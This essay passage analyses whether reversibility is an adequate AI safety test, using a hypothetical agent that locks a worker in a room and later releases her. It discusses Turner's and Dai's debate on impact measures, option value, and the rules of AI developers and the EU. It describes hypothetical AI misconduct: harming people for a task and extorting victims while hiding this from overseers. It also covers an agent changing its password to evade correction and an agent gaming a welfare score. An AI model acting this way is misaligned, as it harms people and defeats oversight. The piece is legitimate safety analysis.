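Maitzen notes in a footnote that innocence can excuse an accidental harm without justifying it. The accidental agent shouldn't have locked Ann in, but we may blame it less, or blame whoever was supposed to maintain the sensor. Shiffrin allows that some harms may also be worse when they result from negligence or malice than when they are accidental. The excuse doesn't depend on the repair in either case, since the confinement would still have been an accident if the lock had jammed and the agent couldn't open it.

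The repair is still evidence of what the agent is likely to do next. The accidental agent opens the door because it has discovered that someone is inside, which is some evidence that it will avoid locking people in when it knows they are there. The planning agent also opens the door, but it had already planned to do so when it decided to lock Ann in. Its repair is evidence that it carries out its plans, and one of those plans was to confine somebody for the sake of a delivery. We should expect it to do the same whenever the delivery outweighs the burden of making amends.

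Cheaper repair therefore affects the two agents differently. Suppose the planning agent weighs only the cost of a $50 dinner against the benefit to each delivery. It will lock someone in whenever doing so makes the delivery worth over $50 more. If the dinner costs $20 instead, the agent will lock people in more often. The price of dinner doesn't affect how often a sensor fails, but it might affect an agent that decides how carefully to check the room. That agent could save money by checking less and apologising more, and its accidents would then start to look like the result of a policy.

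Planning to repair a harm isn't always a bad sign. A surgeon plans both the incision and the stitches, and would be far more dangerous without planning the stitches. But the patient needs the operation and has usually agreed to it. An agent that plans to release Ann is likewise better than one that plans to leave her there, as long as it still releases her when a second delivery arrives at five to three.

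One episode may not be enough to tell the two agents apart, particularly if we only have the door's log. It would help to know what each agent does if Ann starts shouting at ten past two, while the equipment is still in the corridor. Her shouting gives the agent that made a mistake a new reason to stop the carts and let her out, whereas the agent that planned the hour already knew she was there.

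## The case for reversibility as a safety test

A designer can accept that the agent harmed Ann, and that letting her out at three didn't justify it, and still use a test that allows the agent to lock her in. On the threshold claim, the test is meant only to catch mistakes that nobody could put right afterwards, and the people who run the agent can deal with the rest.

The best reason to limit the test in this way is that it has to work even when the agent has learned the wrong values. Alexander Turner made a similar argument in 2018, when he listed the properties of a good side-effect penalty and included that it shouldn't depend on knowing what people value. Designers want a penalty because they suspect they will fail to teach the agent human values, and a penalty that relies on the same teaching would fail too. Suppose the agent has wrongly concluded that Ann enjoys being shut in. A penalty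 based on its estimate of her welfare would be zero whether it locked her door or welded it shut, but a check on whether the door can still open would prevent the welding.

Turner added that if a measure reliably distinguished good changes from bad ones, the rest of the design would be unnecessary, because an agent that only minimised that measure would already do what people want.

This is a strong argument, but as in Armstrong's bucket of water example, somebody still has to decide which lasting changes are serious. On AXRP, Daniel Filan contrasted an action that happens to change next year's weather, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect, with deliberately steering a hurricane into a major city, which should. A designer who makes that judgement about lasting changes can't rule out making it about temporary ones, though that may well be harder.

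### Turner and Dai on harms people can recover from

The discussion under Turner's list contains the threshold claim almost word for word. One commenter doubted that any measure could prevent every catastrophe without information about what people care about. For example, if people had cared enormously about being better than machines at games, then AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, would have been a catastrophe.

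Turner replied that a low-impact agent could win at Go and still leave people able to beat it, if only by switching it off. A single defeat would be catastrophic only for people whose goal was never to lose, and he didn't think human goals were like that. Real catastrophes destroy people's ability to pursue many different goals. He wrote that "the impact measure has done its job" if people can recover from the bad things an agent does.

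Wei Dai suggested the goal of never causing extreme suffering, even in a computer simulation. Turner had dismissed goals of this kind.

Turner accepted that his penalty would do nothing about simulated minds that suffer inside an agent's own computations, and called this a separate problem. But he doubted that people have Dai's goal. If it means that extreme suffering must never happen, it became impossible long ago, because such suffering has already happened. He thought people instead want as little of it as possible. If they had the absolute goal, learning about one such event anywhere in the past would partly ruin the universe for them forever, and Turner didn't think that sounded right.

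Dai answered that people might still want to avoid being *responsible* for extreme suffering, and that a superintelligent AI could probably cause far worse suffering than any so far. Dai also worried about extortion, in which an AI deliberately causes suffering to get its way.

Turner thought attainable utility would discourage extortion. An agent that gained power this way would be penalized both for the gain and for making people much more likely to switch it off, since it could hardly keep extortion secret from its victims. Dai pointed out that causing terrible suffering might take very little physical effort, so for some goals extortion could be the plan with the lowest impact. The AI might also extort one group and force them to hide it from whoever controlled the off switch.

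Turner was still sceptical, and he also questioned whether the case belonged on his list, because it concerned "temporary object level bad things". He thought preventing those would be a bonus, but not the main purpose of a penalty. Dai asked why not, since people usually describe these penalties as a way to avoid side effects, and bad things an agent causes seem to be side effects "even if they are temporary". Turner said he was working on a long series of essays that would set out his assumptions.

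I think Turner was right that people don't treat one terrible event as the end of everything worth having. This counts against an absolute ban on such events but gives some support to penalizing each one. If people want as little extreme suffering as possible, an agent that causes an hour of agony has done worse than one that doesn't, even if the victim recovers. Turner never denied this, so his position fits the threshold claim and doesn't support the no-harm claim.

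Dai's point about physical effort matters more for designers. A penalty on power may also prevent much suffering, because agents that seize power tend to hurt people. But an agent can torment someone without gaining much power or changing much in the world, so the penalty doesn't reliably prevent suffering. Dai didn't show that a single penalty has to address both power-seeking and suffering, and a designer could reasonably use two.

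The exchange also didn't settle who has to recover for a harm to count as reversible. Society can recover from Ann's death, because everyone else can go on pursuing their goals. A test for catastrophes on Turner's scale would therefore let an agent kill her. People who check whether a software agent can restore a file or cancel a booking are applying a much stricter test, and they can't defend it just by saying that it prevents catastrophes. They need to explain why it should cover an irreversible loss of $50 but not an hour of terror.

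Elsewhere in the discussion, Turner came closer to Dai's view. A commenter imagined an agent that turns the world into diamond mines, notices that no humans are left and puts them back. The commenter argued that a good penalty should encourage the agent to clean up once the damage is done. Turner answered that he would rather it didn't make the mess. He thought impact should be measured "along the arc of the agent's actions" instead of from endpoint to endpoint, since otherwise an agent could do almost anything and clean up later.

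The same complaint applies to Ann's hour. Turner could reply that his penalty tracks the agent's power throughout the course of action, and that the diamond mines involve an enormous amount of power while a locked office door involves hardly any. This reply is consistent, but it means that the penalty could cover every minute of Ann's hour and still be close to zero.

### How Turner's view changed

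By the following year Turner had given up his list. In a comment on Barnett's *Understanding Recent Impact Measures* (2019), he wrote that researchers should start from how people get an AI to do what they want. People give it a goal, see what it does, correct the goal and try again. An agent can spoil this process by changing the world so that what people wanted becomes impossible or much harder to achieve, or by gaining so much power that people can no longer correct it. Turner called both outcomes catastrophes.

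In his later essays, Turner defines a catastrophe for someone as an event that destroys their ability to get what they want. This includes an event so traumatic that its victims can no longer do most of the things they could do before. Ann's panic wouldn't qualify, because after the perfect drug she can do everything at five past three that she could do at two. Turner's later argument for the threshold is better, but the threshold itself is roughly the same.

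He did lose much of his confidence that penalties could restrain very advanced AI. On AXRP (2021) he compared the strength of the penalty to a knob that many developers would each set for themselves, and he expected that one of them would turn it too far to get more work out of their agents. He had also come to think that giving an agent an objective to maximise was the wrong way to make it safe.

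In 2024 he looked back on the old examples and found them quaint. He thought a robot that runs on a language model would know that people who want a clean room don't want their vases broken, although it might still break one by accident. Attainable utility might still help such agents recognise when to check with a person before doing something drastic, he thought, but simply asking them to check might be enough.

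These doubts are about whether people would use a penalty properly and whether it suits modern systems. They did not come from Dai's objection, and they apply to any test, including one that counted temporary suffering.

### What an open choice is worth

Economists have a more exact argument for avoiding irreversible acts. In a 1974 paper on whether to develop natural land, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that keeping a choice open can be valuable in itself if one expects to learn something before making it. Claude Henry showed the same in a separate paper that year. A calculation that relies only on today's estimates leaves this value out, so it favours irreversible choices too often.

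Suppose an agent that looks after a company's server finds a folder of old recordings. Storing it costs $40 a month. There is a 20 per cent chance that an auditor will ask for the recordings in two months, and if the company can't produce them it will have to pay $300. In one month the company will find out whether the audit is going ahead. The agent has three plans to choose from:

- Delete the folder now, at an expected cost of 0.2 × $300, or $60.
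- Keep it for both months whatever happens, at a cost of $80.
- Keep it for one month, and then keep it for another only if there will be an audit. The expected cost is $40 + 0.2 × $40, or $48.

If the company weren't going to learn anything before the audit, the third plan wouldn't be available and the agent should delete the folder, because $60 is less than $80. Since the company will learn something, the agent should wait. The chance to learn reduces the cost of keeping the folder from $80 to $48. The $32 difference is the option value, which would be lost if the agent deleted the folder now.

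The reversible choice still has a cost in this calculation, because the first $40 is gone whether or not the audit happens. Now suppose that the full disk also slows down a colleague's work that month, costing her $15, and that everything runs normally afterwards. The option value is still $32, but waiting now costs $63, so the agent should delete the folder. An agent that only checked for reversibility would wait, ignoring a cost that must be counted under Arrow, Fisher and Henry's argument.

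The argument helps even less with Ann. Option value gives the agent a reason to prefer a reversible act to an irreversible one when it isn't sure which is better, but at two o'clock both of its choices were reversible. It could lock Ann in and let her out later, or leave the door open and lock it later. Leaving the door open would also spare her an hour shut in a room.

### Correcting a mistaken agent

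Turner's 2019 comment suggests another defence of the threshold. Designers and agents will make mistakes, but the damage stays limited as long as people can notice a mistake, stop the agent and change its instructions.

Suppose the agent starts locking someone in once a week and each victim loses 15 points. If the staff complain after the first week and the owner changes the instructions, the total loss is 15 points. If nobody can change them, the loss reaches 780 points in a year. A single mistake fifty times as bad, corrected before it happened again, would be better because the loss would be 750 points. A designer with limited time therefore has good reason to protect people's ability to correct the agent before worrying about the size of each mistake.

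Turner thought this was roughly right for small deployments. An agent in a warehouse might wander off to a distant corner instead of smashing the furniture, and its owner could then fix the problem. He wasn't optimistic about using it for AI powerful enough to transform the world. Another participant in the 2018 discussion expected more gradual trouble, with people coming to depend on AI systems in a world changing too fast for them to follow. Things could go badly wrong over months or years even if a reversibility check would find no single step to stop.

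The argument also supports preserving people's control over the agent, which is narrower than preserving reversibility in general. An agent that burns an old chair leaves people just as able to correct it, while an agent that changes its own password can make itself very hard to correct, even though anyone who knows the new password could change it back in a second.

More importantly for undone harms, people can correct only what they notice. If Ann sleeps through the hour she is locked in, or takes the drug, she won't complain, and the owner will find everything in order. The agent passes the test, nobody changes its instructions, and it locks somebody in again the next week. The better an agent is at restoring things, the less evidence it leaves that anything needs correcting. So even a designer who cares only about correction has a reason to make the agent record and report the harms it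 undoes.

### How developers and EU law use reversibility

Few organisations that write rules for AI rely on reversibility alone. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, lists reversibility among the factors Claude should consider, along with a harm's severity and likelihood, how many people it would affect and whether they have consented to the risk. Anthropic also wants Claude to be especially careful about destructive actions when it works on its own, because stopping to ask is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. Under these rules, the agent's ability to reopen Ann's door would count in its favour, but her lack of consent would count against it.

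OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, also treats reversibility as one factor among several. OpenAI wants its models to keep side effects small, prefer steps that are easy to undo, and stay within the scope the user has agreed to. An easily reversed action can still fall outside that scope.

OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework for a different purpose, to decide which dangerous abilities it should track most closely. In the 2025 version, an ability has to meet five conditions. It must create a plausible risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The risk must also be measurable and new, and the harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable". Harm that people could later repair can still meet this last condition if it strikes at once, and irremediable harm isn't enough unless the other four conditions are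 also met. Ann's hour is far too small a harm to qualify, which is reasonable because OpenAI doesn't use this framework to judge individual actions.

One provision of the European Union's AI Act uses irreversibility as a threshold. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, including any "serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure". If an AI system cut off a city's water for six hours and engineers then fully restored the supply, the disruption would be serious but hard to call irreversible.

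The definition's other branches don't mention irreversibility. They cover death and serious harm to health, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. If a dialysis patient became gravely ill during those six hours, the company would have to report the incident even if the patient recovered. Reporting rules also need a cut-off, because otherwise the authorities would receive more reports than they could handle. The word "irreversible" therefore sets the threshold for reporting disruptions to infrastructure. It doesn't imply that shorter disruptions are harmless, just as the American torture statute isn't a theory of suffering.

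When the European Commission considers adding a new use of AI to the high-risk list, another part of the Act requires it to weigh several factors, including how easily people could correct or reverse the outcome. But outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights "shall not be considered to be easily corrigible or reversible", so reversibility can't excuse harm to people. Since the right to liberty is a fundamental right in EU law, wrongly locking people in rooms wouldn't count as easily reversible, however quickly the doors reopened.

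The EU's new Product Liability Directive comes closest to treating restoration as sufficient. It covers products, including software, that go on sale after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation if a defective product destroys or corrupts their personal data. According to the directive's preamble, though, the loss of data "does not automatically result in a material loss" if the victim can get it back at no cost, for example from a backup.

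This is sensible for data, and the wording is careful. The test is whether recovery costs the *victim* anything, so it isn't enough that an engineer could restore the files for a fee. The word "automatically" also leaves room for cases in which someone needed the files while they were missing. The preamble concerns material loss, and national law determines whether a victim can also claim for distress.

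The directive doesn't extend this reasoning to people's bodies or minds. Someone whose broken leg heals perfectly can still claim for the injury. But for psychological harm, the directive requires damage that is "medically recognised". If Ann had panicked for an hour and recovered fully, with or without the drug, she might have nothing that a doctor could certify, and would have to claim under another law.

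### What a designer could add

A designer who wants to count harms that are later undone could penalize the agent for what happens before the final outcome, include the welfare of the people it affects, or give it fixed rules about permission.

The simplest charge would be a quarter of a point for every minute the agent keeps someone locked in, which comes to 15 points for Ann's hour. A program can calculate this from the door's log without any information about her. But someone must think of each condition in advance and set a rate for it. A rate per minute also doesn't reflect how bad each minute is. If the agent drove Ann back into her room with a fake fire alarm, she might be terrified for two minutes, and a charge for locked doors would be zero. Adding a charge for alarms at the same rate wouldn't help much, because two minutes of terror would add only half a point.

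Counting welfare would deal with that, but the designer has to decide what welfare is and how to measure it. The *EMIQ report*, a proposal for measuring how AI affects people, starts from the capabilities approach of the philosopher Martha Nussbaum and the economist Amartya Sen, which looks at what people are able to do and be. Its method is to pick the capabilities that matter where the AI system is used, then find a way to measure each. The proposal is meant to avoid disputes about what makes a life good by accommodating many reasonable views.

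It can't avoid all of them. If Ann slept through the hour, a measure of her capabilities would register a loss but a measure of how she felt would not, so the designer has to choose one measure or combine the two.

Measuring how people feel also means monitoring them. The microphone that picks up Ann's shouting would pick up everybody's conversations too, and some staff might mind that more than the occasional locked door. An agent may also learn to improve its score without improving how people feel. If it loses points whenever the microphone detects shouting, it could avoid the penalty by locking people in rooms with thicker walls.

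Turner also worries about shared failures. Rohin Shah has argued that it is hard for one measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let an AI do useful work. Adding welfare to the measure gives up its independence from human values. But the designer can keep the reversibility check independent by running it separately and letting it block actions by itself. Then, if the agent is badly mistaken about what Ann enjoys, the welfare charge won't protect her, but the agent still won't be able to weld her door shut.

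The third addition is a rule that the agent may not confine anyone without their agreement. This would cover Ann's nap, which a penalty based on how she feels would miss. The agent wouldn't have to estimate anything about her mind, but it would have to know what she has agreed to and have some way of asking.

Asking for permission takes up people's time. Under Waghmare and Sufi's check, an agent would have asked about 1.6 times per ordinary run. People who have to approve several actions an hour may stop reading what they approve, and the rule would then no longer protect anyone. A rule against confinement also doesn't cover the false fire alarm, and it still needs an exception for emergencies such as the gunman in the corridor.

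The table shows the result each test would give in five cases. The welfare column counts only how Ann feels, with an ordinary hour scored at 10 and an hour of panic at −40.

| Case | Reversibility check | Charge per minute locked in | Charge for lost welfare | Rule against confinement without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann panics for an hour, then forgets it | Allows | 15 | 50 | Forbids |
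| Ann sleeps through the hour | Allows | 15 | 0 | Forbids |
| Ann asks the agent to lock the door while she naps | Allows | 15 | 0 | Allows |
| A false alarm terrifies Ann for two minutes | Allows | 0 | About 1.7 | Allows |
| The agent deletes the only copy of Ann's report | Forbids | 0 | Depends on how much she minds | Allows |

*How a reversibility check and three possible additions would treat different actions.*

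No column gives the right result in every case. The penalty per minute gives the wrong result for the nap Ann asked for, and only the reversibility check reliably protects her report. A designer would probably use the reversibility check and the permission rule to limit what the agent may do, and a welfare penalty to help it choose among the remaining plans.

These additions would sacrifice less useful work than one might expect. Suppose that getting the equipment down the corridor by three is worth 10 points to the owner, and that messaging Ann first would take a few minutes and reduce this to 9. With only a reversibility check, both plans pass and the agent locks the door, because 10 is more than 9. With a 15-point penalty for the hour, locking the door scores −5, so the agent sends the message. The owner loses one point, and Ann's afternoon isn't disrupted. If she says no and the agent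 has to use a slower route worth 4 points, the owner loses 6. The additions greatly reduce the value to the owner only when the agent has no decent alternative, and in those cases a person should probably be making the decision anyway.
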